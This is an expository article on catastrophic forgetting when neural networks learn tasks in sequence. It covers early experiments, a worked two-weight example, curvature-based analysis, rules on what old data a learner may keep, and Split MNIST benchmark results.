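# Catastrophic forgetting in sequential task learning: supervised and unsupervised setups and what the learner may revisit

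## What catastrophic forgetting is and why training in sequence causes it

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, occurs when a neural network loses much of its performance on earlier tasks as it trains on later ones. Psychologists described it around 1990 in small networks that they used as models of human memory, and it still occurs in the large networks that classify images and generate text. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to train a model on a sequence of tasks without this loss. The difficulty depends a good deal on whether the training examples have labels and which earlier data the learner may revisit while training on later tasks.

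A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a class. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, usually assumed to come from one shuffled dataset. Every batch then roughly resembles the whole dataset, so a step that reduces the loss on the current batch tends to reduce it on the other examples too.

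Sequential training breaks that assumption. The data arrive as tasks, each a stage of training with its own dataset, such as animals first and then vehicles. Naive sequential training learns the tasks one at a time, starting each from the weights left by the previous task, and does nothing to prevent forgetting. Joint training pools the data of all tasks and shuffles them. Researchers usually report naive sequential training as the lower reference for a new method and joint training as the upper one. In the textbook chapter *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Chen and Liu (2018) rate plain fine-tuning as good for the new task and bad for the old one. They rate joint training as good for both, but it is slower and requires keeping all the old data.

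In most networks in this field, an encoder turns an input into a vector of features, called its representation, and a head turns the features into predictions. Several tasks can share an encoder while each has its own head, but separate heads alone do not protect the old task. In the fine-tuning that Chen and Liu describe, the encoder and the new head change while the old head stays fixed. The old task still gets worse because the old head now receives features that differ from those it was trained on.

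### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a network to add. According to Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, the network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, in fully connected layers. Three neighbouring active units represented a digit, so the codes for 1 and 2 shared two of their three units. The inputs for 1+5 and 2+5 were therefore nearly the same, although the answers differed.

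The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9) until it got them all right. It then trained only on the corresponding "twos" facts. According to Murre, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after two. French's (1999) review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy fell to 20% within the first five trials, to 1% after five more, and to 0% by the fifteenth.

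When the same network trained on patterns drawn from the whole set in random order, it learned them without trouble. The weights could therefore hold all the facts, and the order of presentation caused the loss of the ones addition facts. McCloskey and Cohen then imitated a classic study of human memory, in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the old pairs fairly gradually, but the network forgot them abruptly.

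In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found a similar result for recognition memory, the ability to tell studied items from new ones. He trained multilayer networks on items one after another, and they quickly forgot well-learned items as new ones came in. Their ability to recognize studied items also got worse with learning, or rose and fell, where one would expect it to improve. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with prior learning and one with added context, but none solved these problems.

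Using a larger network did not reduce forgetting in a test by Murre. A network had to reproduce ten random patterns of eight numbers each at its output. It learned each pattern almost perfectly before going on to the next and was not trained on it again. After the tenth pattern, the network reproduced the set worse than an untrained network would have, on average over 100 runs. Raising the number of hidden units from 5 to 20 made little difference and, if anything, slightly hurt recall. Murre's explanation is that roughly half of the hidden units are active for any given pattern, so two patterns learned at different times almost always share some, and a larger layer only gives them more units to share.

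How severe forgetting looks depends partly on how it is measured, and accuracy may overstate how much these networks lost. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the addition experiment and found that the network relearned the ones faster than it learned a new set, the threes. The weights had therefore kept some of what the network learned about the ones, even where it answered none of them correctly. French adds that later work found cases in which forgetting was more complete.

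French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of the stability-plasticity dilemma. A system that learns over time needs both stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to acquire new knowledge. Freezing every weight gives perfect stability but prevents learning, and naive sequential training is near the opposite extreme. French argues that the interference has the same cause as the networks' main strength, which is their use of one set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets the networks generalise to inputs they have never seen, but it also lets training on new material change their outputs for old inputs.

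### A two-weight example

A model with two weights shows the mechanism and is small enough to work through by hand. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Task A has one example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. Task B has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 0. The loss is the squared error, and both weights start at zero.

On task A the model first predicts 0, which is 2 too low. The gradient of the squared error is twice the error times the input, here (−4, −4), so gradient descent raises both weights equally. With a step size of 0.25, one step brings the weights to (1, 1), and the model then correctly predicts 2.

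Training now moves to task B, where the weights (1, 1) give a prediction of 1 but the target is 0. The second component of B's input is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the error and never changes. Only w₁ changes, halving at every step to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and on towards 0. As it shrinks, the prediction for task A falls from 2 to 1.5, then to 1.25, and on towards 1.

| Stage | Weights | Prediction on A (target 2) | Prediction on B (target 0) |
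|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| After training on B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Joint training | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows that joint training finds weights, (0, 2), that solve both tasks exactly, so lack of capacity cannot explain the forgetting. Sequential training does not reach this solution because every pair of weights with w₁ = 0 solves task B, and gradient descent stops at the pair nearest its starting point. From (1, 1), that is (0, 1). The joint solution is further away, and training no longer includes data from A that would move the weights towards it. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) builds its analysis on the general property: when a linear model has more weights than the current task can determine, gradient descent run to convergence returns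 the solution closest to its starting point.

Fixing B damaged A because the dot product of their inputs isn't zero. Each step on B changes the weights by some multiple of B's input, which changes A's prediction by that multiple times the dot product, 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. Fixing B required a multiple of −1, so A's prediction fell by 1.

Suppose B's input had been (1, −1), with target 2. Its dot product with A's input, (1, 1), is zero, so the two inputs are orthogonal. Training on this version of B moves the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0). Both weights change by one unit, as much as w₁ changed before, but A's prediction is still 2. Forgetting depends on whether the weight change alters predictions on the old inputs, so even a large change can be harmless.

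The same reasoning applies to the features of a deep network, except that the features also change during training. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, analyse a simplified version in which the features stay frozen after the first task and only the last layer learns. The change in the output for an old example is then limited by the overlap between its features and those of the new examples, multiplied by the strength of the error signal on the new task. Forgetting in this model therefore requires some overlap, but overlap is not sufficient, because a second task identical to the first overlaps completely and does no harm.

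Their experiments on image classifiers give some support for concentrating on the last layers. During the second task, the layers near the output changed a great deal while those near the input changed little, and freezing the lowest layers hardly affected how well the network learned the task. Resetting the higher layers to their values from the end of the first task recovered much of the lost accuracy, far more than resetting the same number of lower layers.

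### Forgetting as curvature times displacement

The example generalises to any smooth loss. Write Δ for the change in the weights between the end of the old task and the end of the new one. Write H for the Hessian of the old task's loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss bends in each direction. Then

forgetting ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ

or, in words, half the squared weight shift, weighted by the curvature of the old loss. The formula is a Taylor expansion around the old weights. Its constant term cancels because forgetting is a difference between two losses. Its slope term vanishes because the slope is zero at a minimum, and the quadratic term is the leading one that remains.

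For task A, all four entries of H equal 2. The shift from (1, 1) to (0, 1) is Δ = (−1, 0), so the formula gives ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. This equals the loss on A after training on B, since the prediction is 1 too low and the loss is the square of that error. The match is exact only because the squared error of a linear model is quadratic. The curvature is 4 along the direction (1, 1) and zero along (1, −1), because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change A's prediction. The joint solution (0, 2) lies in this flat direction from (1, 1), so moving there leaves the loss on A at zero, even though the move is longer than the one gradient descent made (1.41 units against 1).

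*UCLIR* (Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) splits the same quantity into terms for single weights and terms for pairs of weights. It calls the pair terms a hidden cost, because a small change in an unimportant weight can do harm if that weight is coupled to an important one. The pair terms can also offset the single-weight terms. In the two-weight model's harmless move to (0, 2), the single-weight terms add up to 2 and the pair terms to −2. Counting only the single-weight terms would make this move seem twice as damaging as the one that did cause forgetting. The usual form of elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method that penalises changes to important weights, counts only these terms.

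A large network has too many weights for anyone to inspect H entry by entry, so researchers often use an upper limit on forgetting, which is half the largest curvature in any direction times the squared length of the shift. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh et al., 2020) uses this reasoning to argue for training that ends in flat minima. A flatter minimum for the first task means less forgetting for a given shift, and a flatter minimum for the second task tends to make the shift shorter. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the idea to models fine-tuned on safety tasks and then on capability tasks, or the reverse. The models forgot less of the safety dataset with the lower curvature. That agrees with the theory, but the curvature estimates came from only 50 training examples, and the paper presents them as a possible explanation.

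The upper limit ignores the direction in which the weights move, which can determine how much the model forgets. In the two-weight model, the limit is 2 for the move that raised the first task's loss by 1, and 4 for the move that didn't raise it at all. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) makes the related objection that forgetting varies considerably with the choice of second task even when the first minimum is the same. The curvature of that minimum can't explain the difference, so the paper looks instead at the first gradient step on the new task. The full formula can accommodate this finding, since a different second task produces a different Δ, but the flatness of the first minimum is not enough on its own to predict forgetting.

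The formula also has limits. It holds for weight changes that stay within what *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) calls the Taylor neighbourhood, the region around the old weights where a quadratic describes the loss well. A long second stage of training may leave this region. French mentions "weight cliffs", places where a tiny move wrecks earlier learning, and a quadratic fitted at the old weights cannot predict a cliff some distance away. Training also doesn't usually stop at an exact minimum. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026), the old loss still curved downwards in some directions at the old task's solution, and the most negative curvature was 5% to 14% of the size of the largest positive curvature. The same paper stored a Taylor estimate for each old task and used it to predict later damage without the old data. In sequences of five tasks, the estimate's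 predictive scores ranged from 0.79 down to 0.01. The curvature account explains well why forgetting happens, but it is still unreliable for predicting forgetting in a particular network.

### Why half-similar tasks can be the worst

In the two-weight model, forgetting rises and then falls as the angle between the two tasks' inputs grows from 0° to 90°. Task A stays as it is, B's input points at an angle θ from A's, and B's target is chosen so that the weights (0, 2) still solve both tasks. After training on A and then on B, the error in A's prediction is 2 sin θ cos θ. The sine measures how much B still has to correct after A is learned, which is little when the inputs nearly coincide. The cosine measures how much of that correction changes A's prediction, which is little when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. The error peaks at 45°, the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0).

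| Angle between the inputs | Error on A after one pass through A and B | Error on A after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 80° | 0.34 | below 0.001 |

The right-hand column shows that when training keeps alternating between A and B, the weights approach the joint solution quickly at 45° but very slowly at 10°. Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but the weights take the longest to reach a solution that fits both.

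Evron and colleagues prove both patterns for linear regression in any number of dimensions. With two tasks seen once each, forgetting is zero for every possible labelling exactly when all the angles between the tasks' input spaces are 0° or 90°. Their upper limit on forgetting is highest at intermediate angles after one pass, and the peak shifts towards small angles with more passes. Doan and colleagues had earlier concluded that more similar tasks are at greater risk, and Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a looser bound. The theory assumes that some set of weights solves all the tasks. If task B's target for the input (1, 1) had been 0, no method could have satisfied both targets, and joint training would also have failed.

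A long sequence of tasks can cause much more forgetting than any two neighbouring tasks suggest. Evron and colleagues construct a sequence in which each task closely resembles the next, but the last is almost orthogonal to most of the earlier ones. As the sequence grows, forgetting comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. If the last task had directly followed the first, it would have caused almost no forgetting. The gradual change is harmful because each small step rotates the error but barely shrinks it, until the error points in the direction that hurts the early tasks most.

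For deep networks, the evidence comes mainly from Ramasesh and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their first results seemed contradictory. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task was also about objects than when it was about animals, which suggested that similar tasks cause less forgetting. But a network first trained on four classes, two animals and two objects, lost more on the object classes than on the animal classes when its second task was about objects.

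They argue that similarity must be judged in the network's features, which depend on what the first task required. Training only on objects doesn't require a network to represent animals differently, so an animal task still overlaps heavily with the old task but requires different outputs. The four-class network had to learn to separate animals from objects, so for that network an animal task is dissimilar, while an object task has the intermediate similarity that causes the most forgetting. When they adjusted similarity directly by blending the first task's images with new ones in varying proportions, forgetting was again greatest at intermediate levels.

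Predicting forgetting from the names of the classes is therefore risky, and the first stage of training can change how prone a network is to forgetting later. Ramasesh and colleagues added a third category, "other", to the initial two-class task and filled it with images from classes that neither task used. Training then favored representing unfamiliar images differently from the two original classes, which could reduce forgetting when the network was trained on the second task.

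## Deciding what the learner may revisit

In the two-weight model, storing task A's one example and mixing it into the training on B would have prevented the forgetting. Anyone who plans to train in sequence must therefore first decide what the learner may keep. The usual description, "no access to earlier data", can refer to several different rules.

In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi give the standard version, in which the network has free access to the current stage's data and otherwise only to what a buffer holds. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) counts access as part of the experimental setting, together with the data stream and its division into tasks. Measured forgetting depends on all three as well as on the learner. Comparing a method that keeps a buffer with one that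 does not therefore partly measures the effect of the buffer.

### What can persist after a task ends

Raw inputs with their labels are the fullest record of an earlier task, but keeping fewer of them can reduce retention. When *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) cut the stored examples from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, from 418 to four, retention fell for both replay and the other method tested. In place of the missing examples, the paper uses a record of how the original model behaved. Its method uses the gradients of the model's old answers to decide which weight changes to allow, but doesn't train on those answers because some are wrong.

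Labels may need a separate rule from inputs. An input without its label is still useful for distillation, because the learner can imitate the old model's output for that input. A label can also go out of date while the input stays valid. *CAMR* (2026), a replay method for language models, stores every example it sees, but when a trusted source replaces a fact, it archives the old record and stops replaying it.

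A copy of the old model takes the same space however many examples it was trained on. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared distilling from such a copy with replaying stored examples. They split ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, at random into four chunks and trained on one chunk at a time. Distillation produced features about as good as those from replaying 15% of each earlier chunk. Replay with a 3% buffer struggled to match distillation. With a 30% buffer, replay closed about half of the gap between distillation and a model trained on all the data seen so far.

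The same experiments show that separate access to old and new data hurts performance even without forgetting. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the encoder after every chunk and combined the features of all the copies, so nothing learned at any stage could disappear. The combined features still did worse than training on the accumulated data. They attribute this to features that help only when the model trains on both datasets at once, which a model trained on them separately never learns in the first place. The effect appeared with and without labels, although the tests used only image datasets of moderate size. It suggests that measuring forgetting underestimates the harm of a ban on mixing old and new data.

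Summary statistics can sometimes replace the examples completely. For a linear model with squared error, it is enough to keep two sums over the examples: the matrix xxᵀ and the vector yx, where x is the input and y the target. Task A contributes a matrix whose four entries are all 1, and the vector (2, 2). Task B adds 1 to the top-left entry and nothing else. The weights that minimise the total error then satisfy

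2w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + w₂ = 2,

which gives (0, 2), the joint solution. The learner reached it without returning to A's example.

This works because the inputs to the linear model stay fixed. If they come from an encoder that later training changes, the stored sums describe features it no longer produces. *WiMoT* (2026), a method for Wi-Fi sensing, freezes the encoder to avoid this, and stores a count, a mean and a covariance matrix for each class in each domain. Summaries of the loss surface can also become outdated. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* stored the old task's gradient and the 20 directions in which its loss curved most. Where forgetting was slow, a score computed from this summary ranked cases by forgetting with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for the penalty used in elastic weight consolidation. Where forgetting was fast, the summary became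 outdated and the penalty did as well or better.

A generator, a model that produces new examples resembling the old ones, can also substitute for stored data. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) replays generated robot episodes instead of stored demonstrations, and treats replay of 20 real episodes per earlier task as the upper bound. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, a survey written largely at Huawei, write that a generator removes the need to store raw text, but that its samples drift in quality and may contain invented material. A lighter variant keeps prototypes, representative points from which the learner generates examples. García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay*, use prototypes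 to predict numerical values from a stream that has no marked tasks.

Many projects start from a model that someone else trained, so its users never had the original pre-training data. If the developer hasn't disclosed that data, they cannot even describe it. They can replay a public dataset as a proxy, but *Replay on Demand* (2026), which adjusts the amount of replay during continued pre-training, points out that its signal detects only forgetting that raises the loss on the replay data. A proxy without any computer code, for example, would probably give little warning that the model was losing its ability to program.

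Task identity takes almost no storage, but it changes the problem more than most of the other items. If the learner knows at test time which task an input belongs to, it can keep a separate network for each task and forget nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore see the challenge in that case as doing better than separate networks would with the same resources. In *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a case where task identities aren't given, and a factory adds new products but no longer has the old images. They built one defect detector per product, never changed it, and had the system choose a detector for each unlabelled image. Further training helped in some settings, and real old images could support a stronger shared model, but the early gains sometimes disappeared during later tasks. A learner that can't revisit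 old images therefore doesn't always need a method for updating one model in sequence.

### One pass or many

Access rules also cover the current task. In offline continual learning, the learner may go over the current dataset as often as it likes before moving on. In online continual learning, it usually sees each example once, and in streaming learning the examples arrive one at a time, though authors use both terms loosely. These rules don't determine what the learner may keep afterwards, so an online learner with a buffer can replay a stored example many times.

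Forgetting can look milder under a single pass because the learner has changed less. In the two-weight model, the error on A after n steps on B is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which rises quickly at first and then levels off at 1. But after one step, the prediction for B is still 0.5 when it should be 0, so the learner has forgotten less of A but hasn't finished learning B.

*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found a curve of the same shape in a small network trained on each task's data once, without replay. Forgetting rose sharply as the number of examples per task grew, then reached a plateau. The paper's explanation is that more examples also mean more weight updates on the current task. Papers claiming that a method prevents forgetting in online learning should therefore also report the method's accuracy on the new tasks and the number of updates.

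### Reasons for the restrictions

Privacy is the clearest reason for ruling out raw data. *Continual Learning of Object Instances* (2020), a study of telling individual cars apart in images, notes that companies may have to delete historical user records, which affects how they can retrain their models. Ownership also restricts raw data, as when a developer never releases its pre-training data, but that data still exists and its owner might grant access to it.

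A storage limit is less strict, because the learner may meet it by compressing the data. *Lifelong Compositional Feature Replays Beat Image Replays* describes a method that passes each image through the early layers of a network and replaces the resulting features with entries from a learned codebook. The stored codes take up 3.6% of the space of the raw image.

*WiMoT* shows that a method that satisfies a privacy rule can need more storage than replay. Its class statistics take about 18, 54 and 108 MiB in three settings, while the replay data of the competing methods take 8.9, 1.3 and 1.6 MiB. Each covariance matrix covers 512 features, so it has 262,144 entries and takes 1 MiB at four bytes per entry, however many recordings it summarises. Because the matrix is symmetric, storing half the entries would not change the accuracy, but even then the statistics would take more space than the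 recordings they replace. With many more recordings per class, the statistics would take less space than the recordings.

Limited compute can restrict how much old data a learner revisits, even when all of it is available. *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025) considers models that predict quantities such as a car's drag from its shape. New simulation results keep arriving, and retraining on all the old and new results takes a lot of compute. On several of the paper's benchmarks, replay performed nearly as well as full retraining in little more than half the training time. According to van de Ven and colleagues, companies often retrain periodically from scratch on all their data despite the compute required.

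### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

A factory can face several of these restrictions at once. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, 2026) study predictive maintenance, which aims to anticipate faults from machine data, at the German engineering company Bosch. They write that manufacturers often can't feasibly keep historical data for retraining because of its volume, governance rules or the limits of existing systems. Their method, ReCL, stores no old examples and no separate generator, but tries to recover the old training data from the current model's weights.

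ReCL relies on the fact that, in some classifiers trained for long enough, the weights are approximately a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example. It starts with random inputs and adjusts them until their gradients add up to the actual weights. It then mixes these reconstructed inputs into the data for the next task. The two-weight model has a simple version of this property. Its gradient on an example is proportional to the input, and training started from zero, so the final weights (1, 1) point in the same direction as A's input, (1, 1). Someone who has only the weights can recover the input's direction but not its length.

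The study first tests ReCL on three public image datasets and on SECOM, a public industrial dataset. It covers sequences in which new classes arrive and sequences in which the classes stay the same but the inputs change. It then tests ReCL on Bosch's own time-series features from a high-volume precision-machining process, and finally on streaming machine data. In an earlier version with the same title, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) compared six existing methods with and without ReCL, including experience replay, elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting, a form of distillation. ReCL improved the results in every experiment in both versions, and the authors call the gains large.

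These results support the claim that old information in the weights can help later training, even with real machine data. They don't establish that ReCL would beat a buffer of real examples at a plant that is allowed to keep one. The underlying theory assumes a network without components such as bias terms or dropout, and training that has approached a particular kind of solution. ReCL saves storage but uses more compute. The 2024 version reconstructs as many examples as all the earlier tasks contained, so the work grows with the sequence.

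Not every factory loses its old data. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which predicts the quality of arc welds, uses ordinary replay on the grounds that historical welding data remains accessible in manufacturing. That may be true of some plants and not others. An industrial setting alone therefore doesn't justify a ban on old data, and the justification has to come from the particular plant's data volume, contracts or systems.

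### Whether storage or compute is the real limit

Much research on continual learning tightly limits the buffer but not computation. Critics argue that most organisations have ample storage but limited computation. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) let methods keep old data but gave each a fixed amount of computation per step. On two large image datasets, none of the established methods they tested beat plain replay that sampled the stored data uniformly. More elaborate methods used part of their computation for extra calculations, which left less for training.

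Cho and colleagues, in *Forget Forgetting*, consider a middle case with plenty of storage but too little GPU time to retrain from scratch. In this case, simple replay outperformed leading methods with a fraction of the computation, and the main difficulty shifted from keeping old tasks to learning new ones. *CAMR* similarly stores everything but caps the number of old examples the model replays for each new one. Chavan, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Industrial Continual Learning Scenarios*, argue that evaluation concentrates on accuracy and neglects energy use and computational load.

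Cheap disks don't help an organisation that has to delete its records, but this privacy argument applies only to projects with such a duty. It also doesn't justify limiting a buffer to a few hundred public photographs, because a rule against keeping customer records would prohibit a buffer of 200 as well as one of 200,000. Small buffers make most sense on devices with little memory, or where an agreement allows a small sample to be kept.

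Storage can still matter when compute is fixed. Hess and colleagues gave all methods the same number of training steps, and larger buffers still produced better features, so extra training cannot explain the gain. For an organisation that is allowed to keep its data, the evidence favours storing as much as possible and treating compute as the main constraint. Uniform replay is then the baseline that more complicated methods have to beat.

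### Does a kept model satisfy a privacy rule?

Researchers often present methods without a buffer as suitable for private data. ReCL gives reason to doubt this, because it improves continual learning by reconstructing old training data from the model, as an attacker would. Janetzky and colleagues call the procedure a dataset reconstruction attack, and cite work by Haim and colleagues that recovered training data from binary classifiers without any reference data. Reconstruction is harder for some networks than for others, and an approximate copy may be useful for training without identifying anyone. Still, an organisation that deletes old records so that nobody can recover them may not achieve this if it keeps the model.

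Generators raise the same privacy concern more directly, since their purpose is to produce examples like the old ones. A generator that has memorised a customer's photograph can reproduce it during replay. Feature codes need checking too, because someone with the encoder may be able to approximately reconstruct the input from them.

*WiMoT* makes a better case for statistics. Each of its summaries covers at least 42 recordings, and many different sets of recordings would give the same mean and covariance, so nobody can recover a single recording from them. This protection depends on the number of examples. In the two-weight model, the sums for task A come from one example, so anyone can recover it from them, apart from a possible sign reversal in both the input and the target. Even a summary of 42 recordings may help someone guess whether a particular person's recording was among them.

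Whether an organisation may keep a model after deleting the training records depends on what the rule requires. If the rule only requires deleting the records, keeping the model complies. If it requires that nobody can recover a record, the organisation has to test whatever model, generator or summary it keeps with attacks at least as strong as ReCL. If it requires removing a person's influence altogether, neither an old copy of the model nor the current model complies, because the current weights also derive from training on that person's data.

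### How much memory perfect retention needs

Two theoretical results concern a learner that must not forget at all. *Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-Hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) describes each task by the set of solutions good enough for it. An optimal learner must always hold a solution that lies in the sets of all the tasks so far, and the theory assumes one exists. In the two-weight model, A's set is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 and B's is the line w₁ = 0, so the only solution in both sets is (0, 2), where the lines cross.

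The result about memory holds because the next task may require different weights. A learner that stores only the solution (1, 1) for A can't determine which other weights also solve A, so it can't determine which way to move when B arrives. It needs the whole line of solutions, or enough information to recover it. In this sense optimal continual learning requires perfect memory, although not necessarily the raw data. The result also shows that finding a point common to all the sets is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every such problem efficiently unless P equals NP.

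Both conclusions concern the worst case, in which the sets of solutions can have almost any shape. In linear regression the sets are flat, and the two sums described earlier are a perfect memory. With two weights, these sums contain five distinct numbers, however many tasks there are. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every continual learner needs a growing store, or that approximate retention is impractical. Korte and colleagues add that impossibility results of this kind take the division into tasks as given.

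Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, use the PAC framework, in which a learner receives random examples of each task and must, with high probability, reach a low error on every task. They prove that for some classes of problem, a learner that goes through the tasks once needs memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as it would if the learner kept a separate model for each one. The bound holds even if the final predictor can be outside the class of rules being learned.

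Repeated passes over the whole sequence change the bound. If the number of passes may grow with the logarithm of the number of tasks, the paper gives an algorithm whose memory grows much more slowly. For 1,000 tasks, the base-2 logarithm is about 10, though the theorem's constants also matter. The algorithm uses multiplicative weights, a technique that gives more emphasis to cases the learner still gets wrong. The memory saving is possible only if the predictor may take a form outside the original class.

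These are passes over all the tasks, whereas an offline learner repeats only the current one. In the two-weight model, alternating between A and B nearly removed the error on A without a buffer. Suppose several hospitals allow training on their premises but don't allow records to leave. Allowing repeat visits to each hospital is far less restrictive than allowing only one, although the learner stores no records in either case.

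### Remedies that each rule permits

Van de Ven and colleagues sort the remedies for forgetting into six families. Replay trains the network on old or generated examples. Parameter regularisation penalises changes to important weights, while functional regularisation, which includes distillation, penalises changes in outputs. Optimisation-based methods alter the weight updates themselves, for instance by removing the components that would interfere with old tasks. Context-dependent processing uses different parts of the network for different tasks, and template-based classification compares an input with a stored description of each class.

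In the table below, the more permissive storage rules also allow the remedies that need only the current weights. The rows on task identity and single passes apply in addition to any storage rule. Tuning and evaluation need a separate rule because they can also use old data.

| What the rule allows | Remedies it permits | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier data and ample compute | Joint training, full replay | Cost of every retraining |
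| All earlier data but limited compute | Replay of a sample | Cost of choosing the sample |
| A few earlier examples with labels | Replay, updates limited by gradients on stored examples | Number of examples per task |
| A few earlier inputs without labels | Distillation on those inputs, replay with a self-supervised loss | Errors in the old model's outputs |
| Features or class statistics | Feature replay, template-based classification | Changes in the encoder, number of examples per summary |
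| Importance estimates or protected directions | Parameter regularisation, projection of updates | Whether the estimates have gone stale |
| A copy of the old model | Distillation on new data, reconstruction of old data | Memorised records |
| A generator | Generative replay | Sample quality, copied records |
| Only the current weights | Freezing layers, adding new parameters, smaller updates | Ability to learn the new task |
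| Task identity at test time | Separate heads, modules or networks | Growth in size with the number of tasks |
| A single pass over each task | Methods that collect what they need during training | Accuracy on the new task |

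## Setting up a task sequence with labels

In supervised continual learning, the data arrive as a sequence of datasets D₁, D₂, …, one per task. Each dataset holds pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. For each x, the head computes a score z for every possible class from the encoder's features. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, which is small when the model gives the correct class y a high probability. On task t, naive sequential training minimises the average of this loss over D_t alone. Madaan, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning*, write the loss this way, with the head also taking the task's number as input. They also describe an unlabelled version, in which each dataset contains only inputs and the model learns features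 without a classification loss.

The formula doesn't specify which classes the softmax sums over or whether the model receives the task number at test time. Either choice can determine whether a method appears to work.

### Three questions about the same digits

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three scenarios by whether the model receives the task identity at test and, if not, whether it has to infer it. Their main illustration is Split MNIST. MNIST is a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two, for example 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The table shows what the model must answer for an image of a 1.

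| Scenario | Input at test | Question | Output units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Image and task identity | Is this a 0 or a 1? | Two for each task |
| Domain-incremental | Image only | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair (here, even or odd)? | Two, shared by all tasks |
| Class-incremental | Image only | Which of the ten digits is this? | Ten |

If X is the set of inputs, C the set of tasks and Y the set of labels within a task, a task-incremental model has to learn a mapping X × C → Y, a domain-incremental model X → Y, and a class-incremental model X → C × Y. Learning the piano and then the violin is task-incremental, because the player always knows which instrument they are playing. Recognising the same objects indoors and then outdoors is domain-incremental. A model that learns cats and dogs first and cows and horses later is class-incremental if it must eventually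 tell a cat from a cow. The two-weight model is domain-incremental, since one output serves both tasks and no separate input identifies the task.

Papers often describe the setup as "multi-headed" or "single-headed" instead, but "single-headed" is ambiguous. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, single-headed Split MNIST means choosing among ten digits. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018), which makes the same three-way division, a single-headed version has only two outputs and is domain-incremental. Naive training scores about 20% on the ten-digit version and 60% on the two-output version.

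### The Split MNIST results

van de Ven and colleagues trained the same basic network, with two hidden layers of 400 units, in all three scenarios. They ran each experiment 20 times and assigned the digits to tasks at random. The table gives the final test accuracy in percent, averaged over the five tasks, for the two reference points and one method from each main family.

| Method | Family | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
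|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | Lower reference | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Joint training | Upper reference | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Separate networks | Context-dependent processing | 99.6 | – | – |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Parameter regularisation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Functional regularisation | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| A-GEM | Optimisation-based | 98.5 | 87.7 | 65.1 |
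| Experience replay | Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| iCaRL | Template-based classification | – | – | 92.5 |

Experience replay, A-GEM and iCaRL stored 100 examples per digit, and the other methods stored none. A-GEM corrects weight updates that would raise the loss on its stored examples, while iCaRL compares an image's features with the average features of each class.

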